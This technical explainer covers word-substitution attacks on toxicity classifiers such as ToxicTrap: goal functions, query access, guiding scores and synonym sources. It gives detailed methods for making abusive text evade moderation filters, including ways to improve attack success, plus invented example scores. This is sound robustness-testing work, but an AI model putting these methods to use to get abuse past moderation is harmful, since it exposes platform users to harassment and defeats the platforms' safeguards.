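# Word-substitution attacks on toxicity classifiers and the greedy search that finds them

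## What toxicity classifiers do and what an attack on them consists of

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text for abuse, such as insults, threats or hate speech. Forums, newspapers, games companies and chatbot operators use these programs because they receive more text than human moderators could read. When a post scores high, they may hide it, warn its writer or queue it for human review.

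A word-substitution attack changes a few words of an abusive text so that the classifier scores it as benign but a person would still call it abusive. Testers have reason to find such changes before people who want to post abuse do. The two central works on automating the search come from a group at Amazon Web Services. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) introduced a family of attacks named ToxicTrap in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran those attacks and others on a large scale and filtered the results for quality.

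### From text to a decision

Most current classifiers first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network then converts the tokens into a list of numbers that represents the whole text, and a final layer converts that list into raw scores, which can be any positive or negative number. Classifiers differ in how many raw scores they produce and in the rule that turns those scores into a verdict.

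A binary classifier chooses between two labels, toxic and benign, so it needs only one raw score, z. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps z to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if the sentence "Only an idiot would believe this" has z = 2 (here and below, scores without a source are invented), then σ(z) is about 0.88, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 labels the sentence toxic. If rewording lowered z to −0.4, σ(z) would be about 0.40 and the classifier would label the sentence benign.

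The threshold need not be 0.5. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) uses the threshold that maximises F1, a measure that balances missed abuse against false alarms, on the training data. A plugin that connects the forum software Discourse to Perspective, a widely used scoring service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, has one threshold for warning a writer who is still typing and another for flagging a finished post to moderators. Its documentation suggests 0.85 for the warning. Rewording that lowers a comment's score from 0.93 to 0.80 would avoid that warning but fail against a site with a threshold of 0.5. An attack's success therefore depends partly on the chosen threshold, which is separate from the neural network.

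*Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets a Perspective score of 0.7 to mean that about seven in ten readers would perceive the comment as toxic. On this reading, the score estimates how many readers would object, not how strongly, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat.

A multiclass classifier picks exactly one of several classes. Suppose the classes are benign, offensive and hateful, and the raw scores for the sentence about the idiot are 0.5, 2.0 and 0.1. The softmax function raises e to the power of each raw score and divides by the total, which gives 0.16, 0.73 and 0.11. These shares always add up to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the largest, which here is offensive. Because there is no threshold, it can pick benign even when benign's share is below 0.5. If the shares are 0.40 for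 benign, 0.35 for offensive and 0.25 for hateful, the output is benign even though the two toxic classes total 0.60.

A multilabel classifier has a separate sigmoid and threshold for each label, so a text can carry several labels or none. ToxicTrap's multilabel target has six labels: benign, obscene, identity attack, insult, threat and sexually explicit. For "You idiot, you'll be sorry you came", it might output 0.91 for insult, 0.64 for threat, 0.12 for obscene, 0.05 for benign and almost 0 for the other two. With every threshold at 0.5, the text counts as an insult and a threat. Swapping "idiot" for another word might remove the insult label but not the threat label, so a moderator would still see the post. The labels can also contradict each other. If benign and insult both score above 0.5, the tester has to decide whether the attack worked.

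### The four parts of an attack

An adversarial example is an altered text that the classifier gets wrong although its meaning, and so its correct label, is unchanged. For toxicity, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, defined it as a modified text that keeps the abusive language of the original and gets a significantly lower score. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, "imbecile" is replaced with "knucklehead" in "Because Sword is an imbecile!", and a classifier that flagged the original doesn't flag the new version, though it is just as insulting. Replacing "imbecile" with "scholar" would presumably also have got past the classifier, but the result would not be an adversarial example because the insult is gone.

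An attacker can shift every pixel in an image by an amount too small to see, but can't do the same with words. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the main difficulty with text is that it is discrete and the altered version has to respect the meaning of the original. Every word swap is visible, so a "small" change has to mean few changed words, or replacements close in meaning, and the attacker needs some way to measure both.

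TextAttack, the open-source Python library in which Bespalov and colleagues built ToxicTrap, divides an attack into four parts, and both Amazon papers follow this division. The goal function defines when the attack has succeeded and provides a score to guide the search. Here, the attack succeeds when the classifier labels the text benign. The transformation supplies candidate replacements, such as "fool", "dunce" and "genius" for "idiot". Constraints are tests that an altered text must pass, and a good one would reject "genius". The search method determines which word to change first and which candidate to keep. If "fool" lowers the sentence's toxicity score from 0.88 to 0.71 and "dunce" lowers it to 0.38, the search keeps "dunce" and stops because the classifier now labels the text benign. Each score requires one query, which is one call to the victim model, the classifier under attack.

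A recipe is one full combination of the four parts. A researcher can replace one part without changing the others. For example, Zhu and colleagues took five attacks written for general text classifiers, gave them a new goal function, and ran them alongside 20 variants of ToxicTrap.

Bespalov and colleagues write the problem formally as follows. Given a classifier F and a seed text x, meaning the original toxic text, find

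x′ = T(x, Δx) such that G(F, x′) holds and Cᵢ(x, x′) holds for every i.

T is the transformation and Δx the changes made to x. G is the goal function, whose form depends on whether F is binary, multiclass or multilabel. The Cᵢ are the constraints, each of which compares the altered text with the seed. The formula omits the search method because it defines the problem that the search has to solve. Brute force is impractical because a text of 20 words with 20 candidate replacements for each word has 21²⁰ versions, roughly 3 × 10²⁶. A constraint that allows at most two changed words cuts this to about 76,000, which is still many queries for one comment.

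The formula also has no term for the correct label of x′, so it doesn't check whether a reader would still find the altered text toxic. The attack relies on the constraints for that, and they may or may not be adequate. TextAttack's own tutorial gives a harmless example. Its transformation replaces any word with "banana", the victim model is a BERT model that sorts news stories by topic, and the only constraints are that the attack may not change the same word twice or change stopwords such as "the". The attack succeeds on eight stories out of ten. In one of them, replacing "E-mail" and "phishing" with "banana" changes the predicted topic from science and technology to world news, although a human editor might now classify the altered story that way too.

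An attack on a toxicity classifier also needs one particular wrong answer, that a toxic text is not toxic. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) calls such attacks targeted, and calls an attack untargeted if any wrong answer will do. A classifier that labels a hateful text "offensive" has made an error, but the error is of little use to the person posting the text, because the text still counts as toxic.

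### What the attacker can see

The choice of search method depends on how much of the victim model the attacker can access. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) classifies text attacks by this level of access, and NIST uses nearly the same categories.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's error would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. One gradient calculation measures the importance of every word in the text.

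An attacker who can see only the classifier's scores can still learn a lot from them. If deleting "idiot" from a text lowers its score from 0.88 to 0.15, the attacker knows which word to change. ToxicTrap's recommended recipe requires only this access.

If the classifier returns only its decision, the attacker learns whether a text was flagged but not its score. A change that lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.55 but leaves the text flagged looks the same as a change that did nothing, so the attacker can't see gradual progress. An attack is still possible. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) presents one that uses only the predicted label, and ranks this setting as the most challenging of those it compares.

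In a transfer attack, an attacker with no access to the target classifier trains or downloads a different one, attacks it, and uses the successful inputs against the target. Zhu and colleagues attribute the success of this method to models learning similar decision boundaries from the same or similar data. Zang and colleagues' no-access category covers cruder, blind attacks such as random typos, which use no model as a guide. They rate most of these as weak.

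Someone posting on a platform is near the bottom of this scale. Kurita and colleagues argue that such a person most likely has weak signals from what gets flagged, plus public datasets with toxicity labels. The poster therefore learns the classifier's decisions slowly, but can use the datasets for a transfer attack. However, Perspective's demonstration page showed anyone the score of any text they typed, and the Discourse plugin's warning gives writers a decision before they post.

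A tester who controls the classifier has all four kinds of access and can make as many queries as the hardware allows. A tester of someone else's service gets scores or labels through an interface, often with a quota and a fee. Zang and colleagues cite a then-recent score-based attack that needed more than 2,000 queries on average to produce one adversarial example. That many queries would be easy to run on a tester's own machine but conspicuous from a single user account, and Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly fail the toxicity threshold.

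Researchers may test with more access than a real adversary has because, according to NIST, white-box attacks show how a system holds up against the worst case. A more practical reason is that posters can pool what they learn. Hosseini and colleagues noticed that a misspelling that lowers the score of one phrase is likely to lower the score of others, so one patient person could compile a dictionary for everybody else. But people who evade filters in practice may not bother with optimisation. In a study described by NIST, researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring images. The success rate of an automated search is best read as a measure of how much room a classifier leaves for evasion, not of how often users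 evade it.

### From misspellings to synonym search

The first attacks on a toxicity classifier in public use were misspellings. On 24 February 2017 Hosseini and colleagues entered sample phrases into Perspective's website and found that changing "idiot" to "idiiot" cut one phrase's score from 84% to 20%, and changing "stupid" to "st.upid" cut another's from 86% to 2%. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, scaled this up to 1,000 random distortions of each of 24 comments. The average score was at or below about 0.5 for 18 of the comments under light distortion and for 22 under heavy distortion. Tommi Gröndahl and colleagues tested seven hate speech detectors with typos, altered word boundaries and added neutral words, and all seven failed, according to the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's report *Hate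 speech detecting AIs are fools for "love"*. Kurita and colleagues then trained a simple model on a large public set of comments to find the 50,000 tokens most strongly associated with toxicity. They either scrambled or disguised only those tokens, or padded the comment with repeats of its own harmless words. They never queried the victim model, and their human raters found no significant loss of toxicity. A defender can counter misspellings by correcting them or training on them. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) reports that Hosseini's altered phrases scored high when they were entered into Perspective again. Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

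Correcting spelling does not undo a synonym substitution. The methods for finding synonyms that change a classifier's output came from general work on text classification, mainly two 2019 attacks, PWWS and TextFooler, neither of which was about toxicity. Zang and colleagues class both as greedy, score-based word substitution. PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning, and TextFooler takes them from a space of word vectors in which related words lie close together. Bespalov and colleagues applied the approach to toxicity in ToxicTrap, which appeared in the industry track of the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2023. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled the text benign, added a goal function for multilabel models, which they believed to be the first in language processing, and allowed synonyms and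 character changes in the same recipe. In their opening example, replacing the insult in "The village idiot" lowers the model's toxicity score from 92.83% to 0.066%. They name Hosseini's paper as the only earlier attempt on toxicity classifiers, which overlooks the 2018 experiments and Kurita's. ToxicTrap added an automated search for words, aimed at toxicity and run against all three types of output.

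### Two datasets and three victim models

Both Amazon papers take their seed texts from the same two datasets. The larger, Jigsaw, consists of online comments that crowd workers labelled for toxicity and for subtypes such as insult and threat. Its size strongly suggests that it is Jigsaw's 2019 release, although Bespalov and colleagues describe it as the Wikipedia talk-page comments released in 2018. They list 1.48 million training texts, with another 185,000 each for development and testing. Kurita and colleagues, who used both releases, report 1.78 million training comments for the 2019 release and 159,000 for the 2018 one. Anyone who wants to reproduce ToxicTrap's numbers should probably start with the 2019 release, and should not compare them directly with results on the 2018 one.

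The other dataset comes from Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for terms that internet users had identified as hate speech, collected the timelines of 33,458 users who had used them, and drew about 25,000 tweets containing at least one of the terms. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. Of the 24,802 tweets with a majority label, 5% were labelled hate speech, 76% offensive and 16.6% neither.

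About 5% of the Jigsaw test texts in ToxicTrap are toxic, compared with roughly 80% of the test tweets. Even the benign tweets were sampled because they contain a listed term, sometimes an innocent one such as "bird". Training on these tweets gives a model few benign examples, which may make it harder for an attacker to change the model's output to "benign".

The hateful class is also unreliable. Davidson and colleagues' own classifier had an overall F1 score of 0.90 but misclassified almost 40% of the hate speech, much of it as merely offensive. Confusion between the two toxic classes doesn't help an attacker who needs the text to be classified as "benign".

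Bespalov and colleagues trained three victim models on this material, one for each type of output. Two start from DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. The third starts from HateBERT, which is BERT trained further on more than a million posts from banned Reddit communities, according to its Hugging Face model card. The F1 figures below are for the models before any attack. They are macro-averages, which give each class or label equal weight however rare it is.

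| Victim model | Output | Dataset | Starting model | Training epochs | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw-BL | Binary | Jigsaw | DistilBERT | 5 | 0.823 |
| Jigsaw-ML | Multilabel, six labels | Jigsaw | DistilBERT | 10 | 0.587 |
| HTweet-MC | Multiclass, three classes | Davidson tweets | HateBERT | 10 | 0.730 |

All three models use only the first 128 tokens of a text, so abuse after that point has no effect on the score. Even without an attack, the multilabel model misses nearly half of the cases it should catch, averaged over the labels (its macro-averaged recall is 0.515). The attack results exclude these misses because Bespalov and colleagues attack only seed texts that the victim model has classified correctly.

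## Defining success for binary, multiclass and multilabel classifiers

A goal function combines a test for success with a guiding score that the search is designed to increase. The right choice for each depends on the classifier's output type, and a poor choice for either distorts the reported success rate.

### Why the wrong answer has to be "benign"

Attacks on text classifiers usually aim for any wrong class. TextAttack's *untargeted classification* code treats an attack as complete once the top-scoring class differs from the correct one. TextAttack lists this goal for A2T, one of the five general attacks that Zhu and colleagues adapted. The goal suits a news-topic classifier, where one wrong answer is about as bad as another.

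On a three-class toxicity classifier, an attack can meet the untargeted goal without making a toxic tweet pass as benign. Suppose a tweet scores 0.60 for hateful, 0.35 for offensive and 0.05 for benign, and swapping one word changes these to 0.42, 0.52 and 0.06. The predicted class is now offensive, so the attack has succeeded although the tweet still counts as toxic. The guiding score makes this worse because it rises with any fall in the hateful score. It therefore ranks that swap above one that lowers hateful to 0.45 and raises benign to 0.40, which is much closer to what a poster wants. Davidson and colleagues' classifier confused hateful with offensive tweets even without an attack, so an untargeted search could reach a high success rate on hateful tweets against a classifier that lets almost no abuse through.

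A binary classifier can mislabel a toxic seed text only as benign, so the untargeted goal causes no problems as long as every seed is toxic. If a tester uses it on a whole test set, the attack also alters benign texts and counts a success whenever the classifier labels one of them toxic. About 95% of Jigsaw's test comments are benign, so the resulting success rate could reflect false alarms more than missed abuse.

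Changing a post's label from hateful to offensive might help the poster, for example if the platform suspends users for hateful posts but only warns them for offensive ones. The tester should define this change as a separate goal, because counting "any wrong class" as success would also include changes from offensive to hateful.

### One class per text

For binary and multiclass classifiers, Bespalov and colleagues define success as

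G(F, x′) := { F(x′) = b; F(x) ≠ b }

where b is the benign class. The condition on x′ rules out the move from hateful to offensive. The condition on x means that the classifier must have flagged the seed text, so the attack gets no credit for abuse that the classifier was missing anyway. As written, the formula would accept a hateful seed that the classifier had called offensive, but the experiments used only seeds that the victim model had classified correctly.

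The guiding score is the model's output for the benign class. In a binary classifier with a threshold of 0.5, a text succeeds if its benign score is above 0.5, so every success ranks above every failure. With three classes, a failure can rank above a success. In the earlier three-class example, benign was the top class with 0.40, but a text with a benign score of 0.45 fails if its offensive score is 0.53. A search that checks only its top-scoring candidate would miss the successful text. TextAttack's TargetedBonus goal function fixes this by adding 1 to the score whenever the target class has the highest output. The successful text then scores 1.40, while the other still scores 0.45.

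TextAttack's *targeted classification* code also treats the goal as complete if the text's correct label is already the target, so an attack on a benign text ends immediately. The library's TargetedStrict variant drops that condition, but if the classifier had wrongly flagged a benign text, this variant could count correcting the error as a successful attack. Attacking only toxic texts avoids both problems.

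### Several labels per text

For multilabel classifiers, Bespalov and colleagues need a longer definition:

G(F, x′) := { F_b(x′) = 1; F_b(x) = 0; F_t(x′) = 0 for every t in T }

Here F_b is the on/off output for the benign label, F_t is the output for toxic label t, and T is the set of all toxic labels. In the earlier example, "You idiot, you'll be sorry you came", the classifier switches on insult and threat. A successful attack must switch both of them off, leave the other toxic labels off, and switch benign on.

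The benign condition matters because the model learns benign and the toxic labels as separate outputs, which can disagree even though a comment in the training data counts as benign exactly when it has no toxicity label. A text might score 0.45 for benign and under 0.5 for every toxic label, which leaves all the labels off. Under ToxicTrap's goal, the attack has then failed. In this respect the goal is stricter than a real poster's, since a platform that acts on toxic labels would let the text through.

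Still, one reason to keep the condition is that some comments in the original annotations have the general "toxic" label without any subtype, such as insult or threat. If a model has outputs only for benign and the subtypes, the correct output for such a comment is every label off. The correct output for a harmless comment differs only in that the benign label is on.

Bespalov and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure, their Algorithm 1, which works like this:

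1. The search proposes a candidate by changing the text.
2. If the candidate breaks the constraints, the algorithm discards it.
3. The victim model scores the candidate on each label.
4. The algorithm adds up the guiding score, S = s_b + Σ(1 − s_t), which is the benign score plus, for each toxic label, 1 minus that label's score.
5. If S is higher than the best value so far, the algorithm stores it and then tests for success: benign must be above 0.5 and every toxic label below 0.5.

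The loop ends at the first success or when the allowed number of trials runs out. Anyone coding from the paper should note that T means the toxic labels in the definition, but in the algorithm it means the labels whose scores the attack tries to raise, which here is just benign. A single setting controls both thresholds, so raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 requires the benign score to exceed 0.7 and every toxic score to fall below 0.3. This is useful to a tester who wants examples that succeed by a clear margin, but it doesn't help with a platform whose thresholds differ by label.

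### When the best score belongs to a failure

The guiding score in step 4 and the success test in step 5 can disagree. Take an invented classifier with four labels and two candidates:

| | Benign | Obscene | Insult | Threat | Guiding score S | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.70 | No |
| Candidate B | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 2.22 | Yes |

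A's benign score is too low and its insult score is too high, but its very low scores for obscene and threat make up for this in the sum. B succeeds because its score for every label is on the right side of the threshold, though only just. A search that keeps the candidate with the highest sum will still keep A instead of B.

The outcome of Algorithm 1 depends on the order of the candidates. If B comes first and beats the best score so far, the algorithm tests it and reports a success. If A comes first, the best score becomes 2.70, and the algorithm never tests B because its score of 2.22 is not higher.

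The range of scores that could belong to either a success or a failure grows with the number of labels. With L labels, a success needs every term of the sum to be above 0.5, so its total is above L/2. A failure needs only one term at or below 0.5, so its total can be as high as L − 0.5. The ambiguous range therefore runs from 2 to 3.5 for four labels and from 3 to 5.5 for ToxicTrap's six. The binary case has only one term, so no score is ambiguous.

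The search code in TextAttack, the library behind ToxicTrap, has a similar weakness. Its beam search, which carries several promising texts forward at each step, scores all the candidates but checks only whether the highest-scoring one has succeeded. Given both A and B, it would check A and go on to another round. It might keep B as a starting point for further changes, but it would not return B. If the constraints then allowed no further change, it would return A, and the attack would count as a failure even though B had succeeded against the victim model. Greedy search, which carries only one text forward, would drop B.

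This flaw probably had little effect on ToxicTrap's headline results. The recommended recipe succeeded on 98.75% of the texts it attacked on the multilabel model, so at most 1.25% of the attacks can have failed for this reason. The conflict also arises only when several toxic labels score just under their thresholds at once. In the more common case where insult is the only toxic label involved, moving it from 0.55 to 0.45 and benign from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the sum and turns a failure into a success. The flaw may have made some attacks change more words and use more queries than necessary. It matters more against a hardened classifier, where more attacks fail and a tester could mistake failures of the search for robustness in the model.

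### Better guiding scores

The simplest fix is to test every candidate for success, whatever its guiding score. This requires no extra queries because the victim model has already scored them all. In Algorithm 1, the success test would move out of the "if S is higher" branch.

A bonus for success, as in TargetedBonus, also works, but it has to be larger. A success can score almost (L − 1)/2 below a failure, which is 2.5 for six labels, so adding 1 isn't always enough, but adding L is. TargetedBonus itself can report false successes on a multilabel model, because it applies a softmax to any outputs that don't add up to 1 and then checks which is largest. If benign scores 0.80 and insult 0.70, it reports a success, although the classifier still labels the text an insult. TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* lists no goal function for multilabel classifiers, so a tester has to write one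 or obtain Bespalov and colleagues' extension.

Both repairs ensure that the search identifies a success, but it still chooses among failures by the plain sum. One alternative that also changes this choice is to score each text by its worst label, the smallest of the benign score and the values 1 − s_t. A gets 0.40 and B gets 0.52. A text succeeds exactly when its worst-label score is above 0.5, so every success outranks every failure. However, the score does not change when only other labels improve. Suppose a text has 0.95 for insult, 0.90 for threat and 0.06 for benign. A swap that cuts threat to 0.20 and leaves insult unchanged is real progress, but the worst-label score stays at 0.05. A greedy search that uses this score to measure word importance would therefore assign no importance to the threatening word.

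*Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which deals with images, uses a score that avoids this. The score adds up how far each label is from the required side of its threshold and ignores labels that are already there. In the invented case, A is 0.10 short on benign and 0.05 over on insult, a total of 0.15, and B's total is 0. Lower is better, so B wins. Cutting the threat score from 0.90 to 0.20 in the example above would lower the total by 0.40, so the search would detect the improvement. When Song and colleagues choose among finished attempts, they keep the one that gets the most labels right and break ties by the smaller change to the input. This rule also selects B, which gets four labels right, compared with two for A.

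| Guiding score | A (fails) | B (succeeds) | Search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, higher is better | 2.70 | 2.22 | A |
| Worst label, higher is better | 0.40 | 0.52 | B |
| Total shortfall, lower is better | 0.15 | 0 | B |
| Labels on the required side, higher is better | 2 | 4 | B |

For a greedy search, the total shortfall looks like the best of these. It never ranks a failure above a success, and it rewards progress on every label that still needs to move. But it doesn't reward going past a threshold, so it tends to produce examples that only just succeed and may fail against a slightly different model. A tester can correct for that by setting the thresholds a little tighter than the classifier's own. Bespalov and colleagues compared searches, constraints and sources of synonyms, but not guiding scores, so we don't know how much the choice of score would change their results.

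### Whether ToxicTrap was the first multilabel attack on text

Qaraei and Babbar published a multilabel attack on text classifiers in December 2021, about a year and a half before ToxicTrap, which Bespalov and colleagues mistakenly believed was the first such attack in language processing. The earlier paper, *Adversarial Examples for Extreme Multilabel Text Classification*, attacked classifiers that tag each document with a few labels from a set of 13,330 for Amazon products or 30,938 for Wikipedia articles.

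Their method is close to ToxicTrap's. It masks each word in turn and ranks the words by how much masking them lowers the total score of the targeted labels. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it uses a BERT model to suggest replacements and keeps the one that lowers the total most. In one of their examples, replacing "executives" with "companies" in an article on Gregg shorthand removes the label "shorthand" from the model's top five.

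The two goals differ. For Qaraei and Babbar, an attack that removes a label succeeds when the label drops out of the model's top k predictions. This criterion makes sense with 30,000 labels, but a top-five list drawn from ToxicTrap's six labels would always contain at least four toxic ones. Their experiments also targeted one label at a time, whereas in ToxicTrap every label must match its target at once. A fair priority claim would be that ToxicTrap seems to be the first multilabel attack aimed at toxicity classifiers, and the first on text that must turn every toxic label off and the benign label on at the same time.

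Even that pattern is a special case of a definition from work on images, in which Song and colleagues let the attacker choose one set of labels to flip and another to keep. ToxicTrap's goal is the case where the attacker flips the benign label and every toxic label that is on, and keeps the toxic labels that are already off. *LESSON* (2024), a paper on attacks against power-grid monitoring, mentions a study of hiding all the labels of an image, which is even closer to ToxicTrap's goal. Bespalov and colleagues cite neither Song's work nor Qaraei and Babbar's.

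The ToxicTrap paper also states that simply adapting binary or multiclass attacks to multilabel models isn't feasible. That is true if "simply" means running them unchanged, but such attacks can be modified to work on multilabel models. ToxicTrap turns five general text attacks into multilabel ones by replacing their goal functions, and *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) tests eight image attacks that other researchers had adapted from multiclass to multilabel models.

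The older work also helps explain why attacks can so often achieve such a demanding goal. Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, measured how many labels an attacker can flip with a limited change to the input. Their datasets cover spyware, biology and images, not text. They note that a successful attack on one label tends to shift closely correlated labels too, and *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021) bases a measure of vulnerability on the same effect. Toxicity labels probably behave this way. One vulgar insult can trigger both the "obscene" and "insult" labels, and replacing that one word may remove both. Many comments presumably have only one toxic subtype, which would also make the goal easier than it sounds.

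Qaraei and Babbar found that rare labels were much easier to remove than common ones, sometimes by changing a single word. If toxicity classifiers share that pattern, an overall success rate could hide a weakness on a rare but serious label such as threat. A tester can check for this by reporting success separately for seeds that carry each label.

Not all later work uses ToxicTrap's definition. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) attacks multilabel text classifiers using only their predicted labels, and aims to minimise the overlap between the original and new label sets. For toxicity, this again lets an attack succeed by moving a comment from one toxic class to another. If an attack changes a comment's labels from insult and threat to obscene, the overlap is zero, but the classifier still labels the comment as toxic.

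### Classifiers without a benign label, and platforms with their own rules

Some multilabel classifiers have outputs for kinds of abuse but none for benign text. The natural goal is then to take a seed text with at least one label on and alter it so that every label is off. The score that guides the search no longer has a benign term, and the rest of the method stays the same.

TextAttack offers something similar called LogitSum, which tries to lower the sum of all the model's outputs. By default, it counts an attack as a success when the first output alone falls below 0.5. This is reasonable if the first output is an overall toxicity score and the platform acts on that score. But if the first output is "obscene", an attack can count as a success even though the classifier still labels the comment a threat.

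The alternative is to limit the sum of the label scores. With outputs between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.5 guarantees that every label is below 0.5, but it rejects a text with 0.3 for insult and 0.3 for obscene, even though both scores are below 0.5. A higher limit accepts some texts with a label above 0.5. The code doesn't apply a sigmoid, so the tester must make sure that the model wrapper does. With raw scores, a strongly negative value for one label can cancel a positive value for another. For example, 1 for insult and −6 for threat add up to −5, although a raw score of 1 corresponds to an insult score of 0.73.

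The practical definition of success also depends on how the platform uses the scores. A games company might remove threats automatically and leave insults to each player's filter settings. Suppose it removes messages with a threat score of 0.60 or more. "You idiot, you'll be sorry you came" scored 0.64 for threat and 0.91 for insult, so a rewording that lowers the threat score to 0.55 gets the message through, even if the insult score doesn't change. Under ToxicTrap's goal, that would count as a failure. Yang and colleagues describe the same behaviour among spyware makers, who disguise a program's worst functions, such as recording phone calls, but leave milder ones, such as GPS tracking, visible so that it passes for a parental-control app.

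A platform can also be stricter than the standard goal. For example, candidate B would fail on a site that hides anything scoring above 0.40 for insult.

One definition covers all these cases. Let P be the set of labels that the platform acts on and τ_l its threshold for label l. The attack succeeds if

s_l(x) ≥ τ_l for at least one l in P, and s_l(x′) < τ_l for every l in P.

The matching guiding score is again the total shortfall, Σ max(0, s_l − τ_l) over the labels in P, with lower values better. For a single toxicity score, TextAttack's untargeted goal has a nearly equivalent option, in which the tester sets a maximum score and the attack succeeds when the correct label's output falls below it. A tester who doesn't know the platform's thresholds can run the attack at several plausible ones. Published success rates are comparable only if they used the same labels and thresholds, and a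 rate measured at 0.5 on every label is of little use to the operator of a stricter or more selective platform.

### The reverse goal

All the goals so far concern abuse that a classifier misses. Zhu and colleagues also define the opposite, in which the attack starts from a benign text and tries to make the classifier flag it:

G(F, x′) := { F(x′) ≠ b; F(x) = b }

Adversarial examples made from benign seeds have been called benign adversarial examples. The transformations, constraints and search can stay the same. Any wrong class counts as a success, because every class other than benign is a false alarm. TextAttack's untargeted goal is therefore the right choice for benign seeds, although it gives misleading results on hateful tweets.

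To hide abuse from a multilabel classifier, an attack has to push every toxic label below its threshold, but a false alarm needs only one label above its threshold. The guiding score should therefore be the highest toxic score, not the sum. With thresholds of 0.5, four labels at 0.40 add up to 1.60 and flag nothing, while a single label at 0.60 flags the text. Qaraei and Babbar also tested a related goal, forcing a chosen wrong label into the top predictions, and found it harder than removing a correct one.

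Zhu and colleagues also thought that false alarms were harder to produce. Their 25 recipes yielded 102,667 raw benign examples, compared with 936,742 raw toxic ones. This comparison is rough because the totals depend on how many seeds each search started from.

A harmless text has to remain harmless after the search alters it, just as a toxic text has to remain toxic. If the search replaces "silly" with "moronic" in "My brother is silly", the classifier may well be right to flag the result.

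The reverse goal is more a check on the classifier than a model of an attacker, since few people posting online would want their own harmless comments flagged. Without it, a tester can't tell a robust classifier from one that flags nearly everything. ToxicTrap would have a success rate of zero against a program that labelled every text toxic, but that program would be useless as a moderator. Adversarial training can push a real classifier partly in that direction if all the adversarial examples are toxic, since the model may learn to treat odd wording as a sign of abuse. Classifiers can also rank in opposite orders on the two goals. Of the four moderation systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, Llama Guard missed the most altered toxic comments from Jigsaw and wrongly flagged the fewest altered benign ones.

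## Choosing replacement words and limits on change

Once the tester has defined success, the transformation and the constraints fix the set of texts in which the search can find it.

### Three sources of replacements

Bespalov and colleagues took replacement words from a space of word vectors, the dictionary database WordNet, and a language model that fills gaps in sentences.

The vectors are a version of GloVe, which gives each word a list of numbers based on the words near it in a large body of text. Words with similar surroundings get similar vectors, and the transformation swaps a word for one of its nearest neighbours. However, opposites also have similar surroundings. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive". An attack using plain GloVe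 vectors might include "genius" among its replacements for "idiot".

Counter-fitting corrects this with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance d between two words as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so d is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. It then adjusts the vectors to make the sum of three penalties as small as possible:

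- max(0, 1 − d) for each pair of antonyms, which pushes them apart
- d for each pair of synonyms, which pulls them together
- any increase in distance between words that were close neighbours at the start, which preserves most of what GloVe learned from the text

At a distance of 0.3, two antonyms add 0.7 to the total and two synonyms add 0.3. After counter-fitting, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The list no longer contains opposites, but it does include a verb, "afford". Words that are merely related can also appear, such as "London" and "BBC" among the new neighbours of "British".

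Mrkšić and colleagues had 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 common words from film and television subtitles. Counter-fitting can correct pairs outside these lists, because moving one word also affects its neighbours. But in a test on a different set of vectors, it failed to bring "dumb" and "dense" together, although human raters had judged them similar. It probably also handles new slang poorly, since the lists came from general dictionaries and paraphrase collections.

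Another weakness is that each spelling has only one vector, whatever its meaning in the sentence. Bespalov and colleagues' adaptation of TextFooler, which uses the same counter-fitted vectors, replaced a slur against lesbians with "embankment" because the slur also means a flood bank.

WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, so an attack that doesn't identify the intended sense can choose a synonym for the wrong one. The replacement may also be a singular noun where the sentence needs a plural.

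The attack hides a word and uses BERT, a masked language model, to predict what could fill the gap. The replacement fits the sentence but may change its meaning. For example, "idiot" and "optimist" both fit in "Only an ___ would believe this".

Four tweets from ToxicTrap's published examples show the difference. Every column used the same search method and part-of-speech rule, and the table describes slurs and vulgar words instead of printing them.

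| Original word | From 50 GloVe neighbours | From WordNet | From the masked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "traitors", in a racist tweet | "betrayers" | "betrayer" | "members" |
| A vulgar adjective for a concert tour | "foul" | "stinky" | "wild" |
| A slur against disabled people | "moron" | "moron" | "child" |
| An anti-gay slur | Another anti-gay slur | "fatigue" | "wolf" |

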